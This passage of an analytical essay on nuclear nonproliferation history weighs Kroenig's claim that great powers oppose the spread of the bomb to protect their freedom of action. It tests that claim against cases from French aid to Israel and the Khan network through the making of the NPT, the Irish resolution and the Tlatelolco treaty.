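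Kroenig's third hypothesis is that France could help because it was not vulnerable to superpower pressure. Yet France belonged to NATO and did not test its own bomb until February 1960, after the help had begun. The misleading answer also suggests that French officials worried about how Washington would react. France may have withstood American pressure partly by hiding the help.

In December 1960 an American intelligence committee concluded that Dimona would include a reprocessing plant and was for weapons. But Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, found that every later American report they know of treated reprocessing as an unsettled question until the late 1960s. Cohen and Burr write in *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* that President Kennedy insisted on periodic inspections. The United States had also turned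 down Israel's requests for sensitive help and, according to the Wilson Center, tried to stop the French from giving it. It accepted the Israeli bomb once it existed. Wellerstein writes that the Soviet Union also lobbied against the bomb.

The United States opposed Israel's nuclear program even though Israel was not its enemy, which is good evidence against the idea that governments object only to their enemies' nuclear weapons. It is less clear that the United States was trying to protect its freedom of action. A 1963 intelligence estimate warned that a clash in the Middle East could accidentally escalate into one between the superpowers. This fits Kroenig's point that a new arsenal can draw great powers into a crisis, but the worst outcome of such a crisis would have been nuclear war, so Americans had as much reason to fear for their lives as for their country's influence.

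The Soviet position fits both theories, because Israel was the enemy of Moscow's Arab partners. Kroenig notes that Egypt asked the Soviet Union and then China for sensitive help from the 1960s onwards and that both refused. Moscow's refusal to help a friend is more telling than its position on Israel, because one would expect it of a superpower that disliked new arsenals even in friendly hands. China's refusal is harder to explain, since China had no way of invading Egypt.

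### China, Pakistan and the Khan network

China's help to Pakistan in the 1980s was even more direct. It gave Pakistan a bomb design, enrichment technology and, by Michael's account, 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for two basic bombs. Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was running. China and Pakistan shared an enemy in India, and a Pakistani arsenal that tied down the Indian army would do China no harm if it had no prospect of fighting in Pakistan. In return, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan gave China technology he had stolen in Europe for advanced centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Both countries were seeking military strength, so the exchange gives little support to the view that suppliers want money.

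Khan then became a supplier himself. According to the think tank Carnegie (2010), which hosted a discussion between Kroenig and the nuclear analyst David Albright, Khan's network sold Libya a plant with 6,000 centrifuges, a factory for making more and a weapon design. The network also supplied centrifuges to North Korea and a few to Iran.

Kroenig considers these transfers Pakistani state policy. He argues that senior officials wanted to put the United States at a disadvantage by arming its enemies, and a former Pakistani army chief, Aslam Beg, has claimed much the same. The government denies authorising the sales. Albright thinks the centrifuges for North Korea had some kind of high-level support, but those for Libya and most of those for Iran did not.

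Wellerstein objects that Kroenig treats Pakistan as a single decision-maker. A sum that is trivial to a government may be very tempting to an individual, and comparing national incomes does not show this. In a state as divided as Pakistan, it is also unclear whose strategy to look for. Wellerstein doubts that anyone can settle this at present.

The details mostly support his view. Khan's network offered Iran 2,000 centrifuges in 1987, when Pakistan and the United States were still partners against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, before the estrangement that is supposed to explain Pakistan's motive. In 1989 one of Khan's associates tried to sell centrifuge designs to South Africa, which turned them down as too expensive. It is difficult to see how a South African bomb would have served a Pakistani plan to constrain the United States, so a commercial motive seems more likely. The North Korean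 transfers are the best candidate for state policy, though they may have had purposes other than constraining the United States.

If Albright is right, one or two of the fourteen cases should not count as state decisions. Money probably influenced the spread of nuclear technology more than a study of governments can show.

### Soviet help to China and American help to Britain

The Soviet Union's help to China is the hardest case for the theory to explain, because the Soviet Union shared a long border with China and could certainly have invaded it. Between 1958 and 1960, Moscow lent China key parts for an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant and trained Chinese technicians, which contributed to China's first test in 1964. Kroenig says that Moscow feared an American attack on China after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958 and wanted to improve China's ability to deter one. On this account,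 Moscow gained more from constraining the United States than it lost in its own freedom of action.

This is a reasonable account of Soviet thinking, but two of Kroenig's hypotheses made opposite predictions, and his theory gives no way to tell in advance which should prevail. Moscow's later behaviour does not resolve this problem. It ended the help as relations with China broke down, and by the late 1960s it was considering an attack on the Chinese arsenal. Soviet forces could reach China throughout. The main change was that China had gone from friend to enemy, so the simpler theory explains the reversal better.

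Wellerstein raises a similar problem about Britain. British scientists took part in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and the United States essentially accepted that this would lead to a British bomb. Kroenig does not count this help as sensitive assistance, and in any case his study begins in 1951. These rules are defensible, but they exclude an important case of a superpower helping an ally get the bomb.

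### What the suppliers got for it

Kroenig estimates that sensitive nuclear assistance multiplied a state's risk of acquiring the bomb by about eight, but the result is no longer statistically significant if any two of China, Israel and Pakistan are left out. These three were the only recipients that had the bomb by 2000, and North Korea followed in 2006.

The benefit to the suppliers is much less clear. France lost Algeria before Israel had a weapon. The Soviet Union helped to arm China and within ten years was thinking of attacking it. China did better from helping Pakistan, since India now has to reckon with Pakistan's arsenal in any war. But a supplier cannot choose who receives its technology next. Pakistan passed on some of what it knew and supplied centrifuges to North Korea, which is now a nuclear-armed state on China's border.

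The cases also do not show that weak states in general gain from proliferation. The three recipients presumably felt safer, or they would not have kept their weapons. But neither China nor Pakistan had to consider the risk of fallout to nearby states such as Bangladesh.

France, China and the Soviet Union, all of which the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states, account for nine of the fourteen transfers, so the suppliers were hardly typical weak states either. Their behaviour is fairly good evidence that governments will sometimes spread nuclear weapons to constrain a rival, but it is very weak evidence of whether a small state with no nuclear technology to export would want them to.

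## The United States, the Soviet Union and the making of the NPT

By 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union, the two governments best able to give other states the bomb, had written a treaty that forbade doing so. The treaty seems to support Kroenig's theory, because each could have invaded many of the countries that might build nuclear weapons and so had freedom of action to protect. But that concern cannot be the whole reason they changed course, because both had the same ability in the 1950s, when neither pushed hard for a ban and each gave nuclear help to at least one ally.

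### Eisenhower and the shared NATO force

Under President Eisenhower, American officials wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons but doubted that they could stop it. In 1956 Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, argued that the United States should "prevent, retard, or minimize" weapons programmes abroad (quoted in Elisabeth Roehrlich's review in *Article Review Forum 68*; Maddux and Macdonald, 2017). Eisenhower was more fatalistic. He said Americans were "sticking our heads in the sand" if they expected to keep their nuclear secrets (quoted in Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019).

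After a series of crises strained NATO in 1956 and 1957, Washington began to share nuclear weapons with its European allies. Leopoldo Nuti, another historian in the collection by Maddux and Macdonald, thinks this can be seen as a form of nonproliferation, since it gave the allies less reason to build their own arsenals. Sharing the weapons also loosened American control over them. When a congressional committee inspected American bases in Europe in 1960, it found that control had become dangerously weak in some places.

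The most ambitious plan was the Multilateral Force, a fleet of missile-carrying ships that NATO countries would own together and crew with sailors of several nationalities. Its supporters hoped it would satisfy West Germany, which had promised not to make nuclear weapons but might not keep that promise forever. The Soviet Union strongly opposed the plan because, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), it feared any step that would bring West Germany closer to the bomb.

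President Kennedy was stricter than Eisenhower about the spread of nuclear weapons. From 1961 his administration discouraged allies from getting them and tried to talk France out of its own. It fitted electronic locks to American weapons in Europe, insisted on an American veto over the shared nuclear force and supported an Irish resolution at the United Nations against further proliferation. Yet Kennedy did not give up the shared force, and he later offered France missiles if it would join.

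Kroenig's theory does not fully fit these years. The United States had no wish to invade Britain, France or West Germany, so their nuclear weapons would do little to limit its freedom to use force. Those weapons could still reduce its influence over its allies, which is another of the five disadvantages Kroenig lists, but in the 1950s Eisenhower seems to have accepted that because a stronger NATO mattered more to him.

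### China's bomb

American officials were much more worried about a Chinese bomb. Under Kennedy, they began drawing up contingency plans for air attacks on China's nuclear sites. They also discussed the Chinese programme with Chiang Ching-kuo, a general from the rival Chinese government on Taiwan, and tried to interest Soviet diplomats in joint action. The Soviet Union would not take part, although it bordered China and had fallen out with it. In September 1964, President Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone. China exploded its first bomb the following month.

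The United States had good reason to worry that a Chinese bomb would limit its freedom of action in Asia, since it had fought Chinese troops in Korea a decade earlier and was now being drawn into Vietnam. But Johnson let China's first nuclear test go ahead, even though China could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. His restraint suggests that he thought the United States could tolerate losing some freedom of action. It doesn't show that he thought the loss was small, because an attack might still have started a large conventional war.

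China's 1964 nuclear test changed American expectations about which other countries might build nuclear weapons. In 1963 US intelligence agencies had judged that India probably would not start a weapons programme in response to a Chinese explosion. Shortly after the test, they thought the chance that it would was better than even. China had also shown that a poor country with modest industry could build a bomb, so many more countries seemed like possible nuclear states.

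### What the Gilpatric Committee feared

President Johnson asked ten people from outside his administration what to do about the spread of nuclear weapons. Their panel, the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, is usually called the Gilpatric Committee after its chairman, Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defence. Its members included Allen Dulles, who had run the CIA, and Herbert York, a physicist who had directed a nuclear weapons laboratory. The committee reported in January 1965.

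The report is unusually good evidence of how Americans close to power thought about the problem. It was secret, and Johnson ordered that only a small group of officials see it without his approval, so the members had no foreign audience to please. But they were trying to persuade Johnson, and the government was divided over whether it could prevent proliferation at all. The members themselves had disagreed at the start. Their staff drafted a presidential directive to carry out the recommendations, but Johnson never formally issued it.

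The committee described the harms of proliferation in this order:

| Harm | Who would mainly suffer |
|---|---|
| A more complex and less stable nuclear balance between the superpowers | Both superpowers and anyone caught in a war between them |
| More suspicion and hostility among states near a new nuclear power | Its neighbours |
| Wasteful spending on weapons | Developing states |
| More difficulty in controlling and reducing weapons | All states |
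| Eventual direct military threats to the United States | Americans |
| Declining American "diplomatic and military influence" | The United States |
| Strong pressure to retreat into isolation | The United States and the states it protected |
| Millions of American lives at risk even after such a retreat | Americans |

Influence comes sixth, but the order is a poor guide to importance because the list moves from events abroad to their consequences at home. The committee introduced the whole list as a threat to American security. It mentioned neighbours and developing states only briefly, but referred twice within a few lines to the millions of Americans who might die. The members therefore seem to have cared most about American security, of which influence was a large part, and noticeably less about the welfare of other states.

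This is a very clear official statement of Kroenig's argument. The committee expected the United States to withdraw from the world because involvement abroad would risk nuclear war, and that risk is how a small arsenal is supposed to deter a great power. But the next sentences fit his theory less well. The members thought withdrawal would not make the country safe, because new nuclear powers, perhaps including some in the Americas, could each still kill millions of people. Proliferation would thus have harmed the United States even if it had stopped intervening abroad altogether.

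The word "influence" is also ambiguous. It could mean the ability to threaten hostile states, as Kroenig's theory would suggest, or the ability to lead friendly ones. The committee warned against new arsenals "regardless of whether they are held by nations currently friendly to the United States" and called France's insistence on an independent arsenal unacceptable. This position is hard to reconcile with the view that governments object only to their enemies' nuclear weapons.

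The committee's members said that proliferation endangered every country, but they said so to explain why an American campaign against it might succeed. They reasoned that other states would probably cooperate because proliferation threatened them too. The committee believed that other countries would benefit, but treated this more as a reason for optimism than as the purpose of the policy.

The committee was prepared for the United States to give up a great deal. It wanted the country to seek a complete ban on nuclear tests, an end to the production of bomb material and a cut of perhaps 30% in both superpowers' long-range nuclear forces. It was also willing to assure India that the United States would act if another state attacked India with nuclear weapons, provided India asked for the assurance and promised not to build a bomb. A government concerned only with its own freedom of action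 would have been wary of that assurance, which could have drawn it into a nuclear war with China.

Other recommendations fit Kroenig's argument better. The committee asked the Defense Department to consider defences against small nuclear arsenals, as well as any weapons needed to back American promises to states that stayed non-nuclear. It evidently wanted the United States to remain able to intervene even where nonproliferation failed.

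### The bargain over West Germany

The committee thought the Soviet Union would probably help, since it was increasingly exposed to neighbours acquiring nuclear weapons. It also saw an opening in the fall of Nikita Khrushchev, who had lost power in the same week as the Chinese test. The main obstacle was the shared NATO force. The members could not agree on whether West Germany would eventually want its own bomb without the force. Some thought the force was essential, while others thought a bigger say in NATO's nuclear planning would be enough. They agreed that the search for a treaty should not wait until they had settled this.

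Between 1964 and 1966 the two superpowers reached a compromise, and the United States let the plan for a shared force lapse. The compromise appears in Article I of the NPT, which bans handing over nuclear weapons or control of them but does not forbid a state to keep its own weapons on an ally's territory or to discuss their use with that ally. The United States could therefore leave its weapons in Europe and consult the West Germans about them, while the Soviet Union got a rule against ever handing them over. In August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts of the treaty.

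The Soviet Union saw the treaty mainly as a way to keep nuclear weapons from West Germany. Nuti cites a document, found by the historian Balazs Szalontai, in which a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations called the treaty "directed against the FRG" (West Germany). The diplomat thought that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, but that a West German one would raise the danger of a third world war. In line with this view, the Soviet Union did not criticise India for testing a nuclear device in 1974, partly because a nuclear-armed India might be a useful counterweight to China.

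This is a strange motive for a superpower on Kroenig's account. The diplomat was worried about a war that would reach Soviet territory, and Germany had invaded the Soviet Union only a generation earlier. One could argue that Moscow feared losing the option to use its troops, which were within reach of West Germany, but the diplomat's reasoning is closer to the usual defence of the treaty, the fear of a neighbour's bomb, which a great power can share.

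The Americans had a different list of countries. The Gilpatric Committee feared that India and Japan were nearing a decision to build weapons, and that Pakistan, Israel and Egypt would then follow. It thought it unrealistic to expect Germany to hold back after that. Dane Swango's research on the treaty supports the idea that the superpowers had a short list of targets. He found that the promise of civilian nuclear technology appealed mainly to states without it, while the states Washington worried about already had it (reviewed in Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015, *Forum, No. 8*).

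Swango also found that the promise required little of the United States. It had shared civilian technology before the treaty, it still decided whom to help according to its wider interests, and it did not require recipients to join the treaty. In the introduction to the same forum, Gavin doubts that either superpower took its duties on technology and disarmament very seriously.

If so, the "grand bargain" is a weak explanation of why so many states joined. Few governments would have given up an option they valued for technology they could get anyway and a disarmament pledge with no deadline. Most signatories must have had another reason. Many did not want the bomb, or wanted it less than they wanted their neighbours to go without, as Nye argued. Others were under pressure from a superpower.

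Others besides the superpowers helped make the nonproliferation rules. *The Nuclear Club* describes the rules as the creation of a wide community of politicians, activists, scientists and diplomats, at a time when decolonisation was bringing many new members into the United Nations. But no coalition could have produced a worthwhile treaty if the two largest nuclear powers had kept arming their allies.

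### Collusion between the superpowers

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, combines pressure and consent in one theory. They argue that each superpower at first saw an advantage in letting selected allies have the bomb. Then France began to defy Washington and China quarrelled with Moscow, and both superpowers learned that an ally with its own arsenal, or close to having one, is much harder to lead.

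An example with invented numbers conveys the main idea of Coe and Vaynman's mathematical model. Suppose that when a superpower arms its friends, it gains 3 in military advantage but loses 2 in influence over them, and the other superpower loses 3. The results for each superpower are as follows.

| | Soviet Union restrains its friends | Soviet Union arms its friends |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains its friends** | US 0, Soviet Union 0 | US −3, Soviet Union +1 |
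| **United States arms its friends** | US +1, Soviet Union −3 | US −2, Soviet Union −2 |

Each superpower would do best by arming its friends while the other held back. If both arm their friends, the military advantages cancel out and each is left with less influence than before. Both would be better off with restraint, but neither will restrain its friends unless it expects the other to do the same, so they had to cooperate. If a government thinks it will lose no influence, it expects to be no worse off when both sides arm their friends than when both hold back, and it has nothing to gain from a deal. On Coe and Vaynman's account, the superpowers were roughly in that position until their experience with France and China showed them that they could lose influence.

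Enforcing the deal takes money and goodwill. In the example, mutual restraint is worth 2 more to each superpower than mutual arming. If forcing one state to comply reduces each superpower's gain by 0.1, they can coerce up to twenty states without ending up worse off than under mutual arming, but not a hundred. The arrangement therefore works only if most states comply voluntarily, and they are more willing to do so because they expect the superpowers to deal with the few that won't.

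Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on data about how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke its rules, and the results supported their predictions. Coe reports that after the mid-1960s the United States opposed the bomb for every state, including some that it suspected of interest but that never tried to build one. Nuti disagrees with them about the causes of superpower cooperation but accepts that they have plenty of evidence for it. The superpowers coordinated their responses to suspicious nuclear activity, pressed other states to join the treaty and gave no help to those that wanted the bomb. Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because some of it was done in private and to the disadvantage of particular states.

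Consistent opposition does not prove the theory, however. Kroenig would expect it from two states that could project power over much of the world, but fear of nuclear war would also explain it. The exceptions are hard to reconcile with any of these explanations. Nuti points out that both superpowers tolerated a client's nuclear program when they needed its help against the other, as the United States did with Pakistan after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

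According to the theory, both the superpowers and most small states gain from nonproliferation. The superpowers keep their influence, and the many states that comply willingly get a world with fewer nuclear powers while giving up little. The losers are the minority of states that wanted a bomb and had to do without. Among them, middle-sized states with the means to build nuclear weapons lose most.

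### Which fear changed American policy?

In *Stopping the Bomb*, Nicholas Miller argues that Americans came to fear that one new nuclear state would lead to several others. If it did, a government could not let its friends have the bomb and still keep it from everyone else, so it would have to oppose them all. Miller thinks China's test in 1964 convinced officials that this chain reaction was likely, and that India's test in 1974 convinced them again after a period of neglect under President Nixon.

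Miller and Coe disagree most sharply about France. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the French bomb of 1960 should have been a turning point, and Coe can point to the measures Kennedy took from 1961. Miller replies that these measures reflected Kennedy's own convictions and his worries about West Germany and China. His best evidence is that Washington held on to the shared NATO force for several years after the French test. It gave the force up, which made the treaty possible, only after the Chinese test. Miller also notes that Coe and Vaynman make the same point in their own article.

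India's 1974 test is even harder for Coe and Vaynman to explain. India belonged to neither superpower's alliance, so Washington could not have learned much about disobedient allies from its bomb. Yet the United States tightened its policy in response, passing new sanctions laws and forming a group with other supplier states to restrict nuclear exports.

Miller's argument also has difficulties. Matthew Fuhrmann, another contributor to the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, found a 1957 memorandum in which the CIA considered it almost certain that West Germany would follow France in building a bomb. If officials already feared a chain reaction then, that fear alone did not change policy. Miller accepts that they had some of these worries but argues that the worries grew much stronger after 1964, and the revised estimate about India supports him.

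Coe also doubts that the chain reaction was ever as strong as officials feared. Seven states had the bomb by the mid-1970s, and the United States was still able to stop most others from getting it. He thinks American leaders' real worry was the Soviet response. Kennedy, for instance, feared that Israel's reactor would lead Egypt to ask Moscow for nuclear help. In an earlier article Miller concedes that only India built an arsenal in response to China's, but he says this was largely because Washington saw the danger and worked to prevent it. That may well be true, but it is very hard to test, because a prevented chain reaction looks much like one that was never going to happen.

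Coe also raises a simpler possibility. China's test showed that poor countries could build the bomb, and India's showed that they could get the means through civilian trade. Each test revealed a gap in existing policy, and Washington designed much of its response to close that gap. Officials would have had reason to do this even if neither test made anyone else want a bomb.

Nuti thinks these arguments all give nonproliferation too large a role. In his view, the growth of the Soviet arsenal came first. While the United States was more or less safe from Soviet attack, it could take the risk of spreading nuclear weapons around Europe to strengthen NATO. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, an ally able to fire nuclear weapons could start a war that destroyed them. The crises over Berlin and Cuba made the danger obvious, and Washington and Moscow both wanted to stabilize Europe.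 Their cooperation against the spread of the bomb followed from that.

Nuti's argument explains very well why the shared NATO force lost its appeal and why the superpowers began to cooperate on several nuclear questions at about the same time. But Nuti writes of "strategic parity", and the Soviet Union did not draw level in long-range missiles until around the end of the 1960s, after the treaty was finished. American vulnerability came earlier and fits better, but it grew gradually, so it cannot explain why intelligence estimates and policy shifted so quickly after October 1964.

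The timing therefore favours Miller's account of the American change, while Nuti's helps explain why conditions were already favourable to it. On the Soviet side, the evidence favours concern about West Germany as the motive. The two governments probably had different motives.

Miller uses the same test of timing against Kroenig. He finds it persuasive that the superpowers opposed proliferation because they had so much power to lose. But he objects that this cannot explain why American policy became much stronger in 1964–68 and 1974–80, or why the United States opposed proliferation in countries that it had no close alliance with and no desire to attack. He makes a similar objection to the view that the United States was responding to fears of nuclear war. Writing in Gavin and colleagues, he adds that states trying to lock in an advantage should have acted in the 1950s, when their lead was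 greatest. He thinks the history looks more like great powers "learning on the job".

These are fair criticisms of Kroenig's theory as a complete history, but they weaken its central claim less. A belief in chain reactions affects how many new nuclear states a government expects, but it does not explain why the government would think more of them would be bad. Someone who agreed with Waltz that more might be better could have expected a chain reaction without being alarmed. Miller explains why the problem looked urgent in 1964, but we still need an account of what Americans thought they would lose.

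American officials certainly wanted to protect their freedom of action, but the record does not show that this was their main motive. The Gilpatric Committee feared that the spread of nuclear weapons would threaten both American influence and American lives. According to CNA, Johnson's highest foreign policy ambition when he took office was to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and he pursued a treaty as a means to that end. Officials at the time had little reason to separate these motives, because each was a reason for the same policy.

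Motives are also a poor guide to who benefited. Gavin argues that the United States acted out of self-interest and that any gain in global security was a welcome by-product. But a by-product can be worth more than the intended benefit, and Kuwait or Costa Rica might have gained a great deal from a treaty that the superpowers wrote for their own reasons.

### Cooperation among the great powers in 2026

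In *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, Petrovics (2026) argues that renewed nuclear cooperation would serve the interests of the United States, Russia and China. She warns that their growing rivalry is eroding the cooperation on which nonproliferation has depended, and that a three-way arms race could lead to unchecked proliferation. The Gilpatric Committee had made a similar case, as it thought other states were unlikely to abstain from nuclear weapons forever while the superpowers raced. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

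Some American allies are losing confidence in American protection. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026) describes three responses among states that feel threatened by China or Russia. South Korea is reconsidering whether to remain non-nuclear, while other states are looking to a smaller nuclear power such as France for protection or building up large numbers of precise conventional missiles.

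Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests why the old arrangement may be harder to repair. A superpower that is withdrawing its protection has less influence over its allies to lose, so it has less reason to object if they acquire nuclear weapons. The threat of retaliation has also weakened. In the 1970s Washington had to worry that a South Korean bomb would lead Moscow or Beijing to arm North Korea, but North Korea now has its own weapons. Three great powers also have to trust each other now, rather than two. In her review for Maddux and Macdonald, Julia Macdonald asked whether China would want to share the work of enforcement as the Soviet Union had, and whether the United States would continue to bear the burden alone.

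Gheorghe also thinks the conditions that let the superpowers block nuclear sales may be disappearing. This doesn't mean that Russia or China now wants more nuclear states in general. Russia would have as much reason to fear a German bomb as the Soviet Union did, and China has reason to oppose a Japanese or South Korean one. Each may keep opposing the weapons that threaten it most while doing little about the rest, much as Moscow opposed a West German bomb but did little to stop India's.

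Petrovics may well be right that all three would gain from working together, but a shared interest does not guarantee cooperation. In the 1960s, the superpowers did not act on their shared interest until China's bomb prompted them to.

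## What small states asked for, from the Irish resolution to the nuclear ban treaty

Before the superpowers wrote the NPT, Ireland had proposed a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons. Its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, took the idea to the United Nations in September 1958, and the United States at first worked against him. Ireland had no nuclear weapons, no plans to build any and no army that could invade another country. Anyone who thinks great powers gain most from nonproliferation has to explain why such a state campaigned for it.

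### Ireland's proposal

Aiken hoped that the world would abolish nuclear weapons. But in the *Address by Mr. Frank Aiken to the United Nations General Assembly* (1958), which opened his campaign, he said it was "quite vain" to expect this soon, partly because nobody could check that a state had destroyed all its bombs. He suggested a trade instead. The nuclear powers would promise not to give the weapons to anyone, and all other states would promise not to make or accept them and would let the United Nations inspect their civilian nuclear work. The NPT later followed the same basic design.

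Aiken gave his reasons a month later in a speech issued by the Irish government as *Press Release containing a Speech by Minister of External Affairs Frank Aiken* (1958). He argued that the existing nuclear powers had great cities to lose and faced rivals that could strike back. As bombs became cheaper, he expected them to reach states with much less to lose, and eventually revolutionary groups. A small state that got the bomb before its enemy would have a large but temporary advantage and be tempted to use it. Because the great powers took sides in most local wars, one old-fashioned bomb could then set off a world war. He thought the danger would grow much faster than the number of nuclear states. The number of pairs that might fight each other does grow faster, from six with four nuclear states to 36 with nine.

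Aiken's argument differs somewhat from the usual defence of the NPT. Ireland's nearest neighbour, Britain, already had the bomb, and no other country nearby was likely to threaten Ireland with one. Aiken feared a world war that would kill Irish people along with everyone else. He said the ban would serve the nuclear powers' interests too. He never claimed that small states would gain most, though he admitted that they would give up less than the larger non-nuclear states.

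Aiken himself used a version of the great-power argument. When critics objected that nobody could detect a secret transfer of weapons, he replied that a nuclear power would hardly want to make one, because it could not do so "without parting with a measure of its own power and influence". He was relying on the great powers' self-interest to make them keep their word. But he also wanted to limit what they could do, and in his September speech he urged them to pull back from central Europe and the Middle East and to guarantee the neutrality of any small state that wanted it.

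### From American opposition to a unanimous resolution

In a secret telegram, the State Department (1958) told American diplomats to answer Aiken by saying that the United States shared his aim but could not accept a promise nobody could verify, and that states must stay free to arm themselves until wider disarmament made them safer. The department also gave them a reason they could not use in public. The United States was arranging to store nuclear weapons in NATO countries for allied forces to use in wartime, and although Americans would keep custody of the weapons, critics could still accuse Washington of spreading them.

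The idea was awkward to oppose openly. Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the United Nations, acknowledged its "great appeal", according to *'A real bell ringer in international politics'* (O'Driscoll, 2025). Delegates approved a single paragraph of Aiken's 1958 resolution, recognising the danger, by 37 votes to none with 44 abstentions, and he then withdrew the resolution. The Soviet bloc supported the paragraph and Western-aligned countries abstained, according to the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*. In 1960 the United States was still abstaining, and Dillon, the under secretary of state, signed a telegram instructing American diplomats to get NATO allies to take the same position. The General Assembly passed that year's version anyway, by 68 votes to none with 26 abstentions.

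President Kennedy's administration switched to supporting the Irish text in 1961 and appealed to its NATO allies to accept it, but a State Department (1961) cable shows Belgium leading the resistance. France would not vote for the text either. The Irish diplomat Ronan (1961) explains in *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that Ireland avoided this problem by arranging for Peru's delegate to propose approving the resolution without a vote. The General Assembly did so on 4 December 1961.

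The Irish resolution won unanimous support only by leaving out American nuclear weapons on allied soil. Sweden made a bolder proposal, for an inquiry into the terms on which states might refuse to host another country's nuclear weapons. Ireland supported this but would not co-sponsor it. The resolution passed by 58 votes to 10, with the United States and several NATO allies opposed, but the NPT contains no rule against hosting.

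Some of the states that backed Ireland had a particular neighbour in mind. Iraq's delegate accused Israel of building, with French help, a reactor that could make material for weapons. Poland's delegate warned that West Germany's demand for nuclear weapons could start a chain reaction. Poland was also repeating Soviet policy, but it had better reason than most countries to fear a German bomb.

Other support probably involved little commitment. MacEntee (1961), then Ireland's deputy prime minister, wrote in *Nuclear Weapons* that the Irish plan denied weak states a right that strong ones already had, and so accepted that "might is right". He also thought it absurd to suppose that Ireland or Sweden would use a bomb less responsibly than the United States or Russia. He believed almost everyone supported the plan because almost nobody expected anything to come of it. That suspicion was fair in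 1961, but it cannot explain why so many governments later signed a binding treaty and let in inspectors.

### Latin America's nuclear-free zone

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 showed Latin American governments that a nuclear war could start in their own region. Brazil proposed a regional ban on nuclear weapons, and Mexico took the lead on the effort in 1963. The resulting Treaty of Tlatelolco opened for signature in February 1967, more than a year before the NPT.

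The preamble to the IAEA's text of the *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America (Tlatelolco Treaty)* says that a nuclear weapon in any Latin American country would make that country a target and start a ruinous arms race. Here the region's own states argue that nonproliferation protects countries from a neighbour's bomb. The treaty is also stricter than the NPT, because it bars members from letting anyone else station nuclear weapons on their territory.

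In return, the members wanted the nuclear powers to commit never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against them. A separate protocol contains that commitment. NTI's *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* lists its ratifications: Britain in 1969, the United States in 1971, France and China in 1974 and the Soviet Union in 1979.

Serrano (1992), in *Common Security in Latin America*, finds that the zone's supporters wanted to limit American nuclear dominance as well as reduce the danger of war. Some participants noticed that the zone could instead increase that dominance by leaving the United States as the only nuclear power in the hemisphere. This became one of the main objections to the treaty. American support was still crucial to the treaty's success, and Washington had encouraged Mexico to lead.

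Brazil became less keen on the plan after a military coup in 1964. The new government wanted to keep its nuclear energy options open and insisted that guarantees from the nuclear powers were essential, while Mexico considered them very desirable but not essential. Argentina was also reluctant, and the Wilson Center's *Latin America's Nuclear Weapon Free Zone* notes that neither country fully joined until the mid-1990s. Cuba, which demanded that the United States return its base at Guantánamo, stayed out until 2002. The main holdouts were the two countries most able to build a bomb and the one with most reason to fear an American invasion, as we would expect from the great-power argument.

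The nuclear powers' promise also did nothing to prevent conventional attacks. The United States sent troops into the Dominican Republic in 1965, during the treaty negotiations, and invaded Panama in 1989, when Panama was a party to the treaty. Neither country would have had a bomb without the treaty, so the treaty did not make these interventions possible. But they show that reducing a small state's risk of nuclear war does not necessarily make it safer from a great power's army.

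### The extension of the NPT in 1995

The United Nations (1995) record lists three rival proposals for extending the NPT beyond its first 25 years. Canada proposed an indefinite extension, which 111 states eventually sponsored. Mexico wanted to combine this with firmer commitments to disarm. Indonesia and 13 other states preferred a series of fixed periods, which would have given them repeated chances to demand progress.

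Western states were united behind indefinite extension. *The NPT in 1995*, from the Arms Control Association, reports that many developing countries feared it would let the nuclear-armed states keep their arsenals for ever without answering to anyone. South Africa, which had recently dismantled its own small arsenal, helped broker a compromise. The treaty became permanent, and in exchange the other members got a stronger review process and a statement of principles that set a 1996 target for a complete ban on nuclear tests. The conference also called for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. Rauf and Johnson, in *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension*, report that 174 of the 178 parties approved the package without a vote.

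That near-unanimity is weaker evidence of consent than it looks. A simple majority could decide the matter, so opponents knew they would lose a vote. South Africa had earlier explored extending the treaty in 25-year periods, and the Acronym Institute says the country came to support indefinite extension partly because of pressure from the United States and its allies. *Nuked into submission* (1995), in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, described the whole conference as a show of power by the five nuclear-weapon states.

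But pressure is unlikely to explain all the support. The treaty had only five nuclear-weapon states, so at least 106 of the 111 sponsors were among its 173 non-nuclear members. Belarus, where the Soviet Union had left nuclear weapons behind, told the conference that the treaty was imperfect but the only possible basis for disarmament, according to the United Nations record. Even the resisters in Indonesia's group wanted to renew the treaty every 25 years rather than let it lapse. They were trying to keep their leverage over the nuclear-weapon states, and they would have had little use for it if they had thought the treaty worthless.

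### India and China

The most serious objections in the 1960s came from two very large countries. One of them, India, supported the Irish resolution in 1961, but Ronan thought its speech was the most critical of the debate. Its delegate said the resolution did not go far enough and that voting for it did not mean accepting that the existing powers could keep making nuclear weapons. India later demanded that the nuclear powers accept obligations matching everyone else's, and it refused to sign the NPT in 1968.

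India objected to the treaty for security reasons as well as on principle. Its neighbour China already had the bomb, and the treaty allowed China to keep it. The treaty offered India protection from Pakistan, which India could defeat without nuclear weapons, but none from China, which had beaten India in a border war in 1962.

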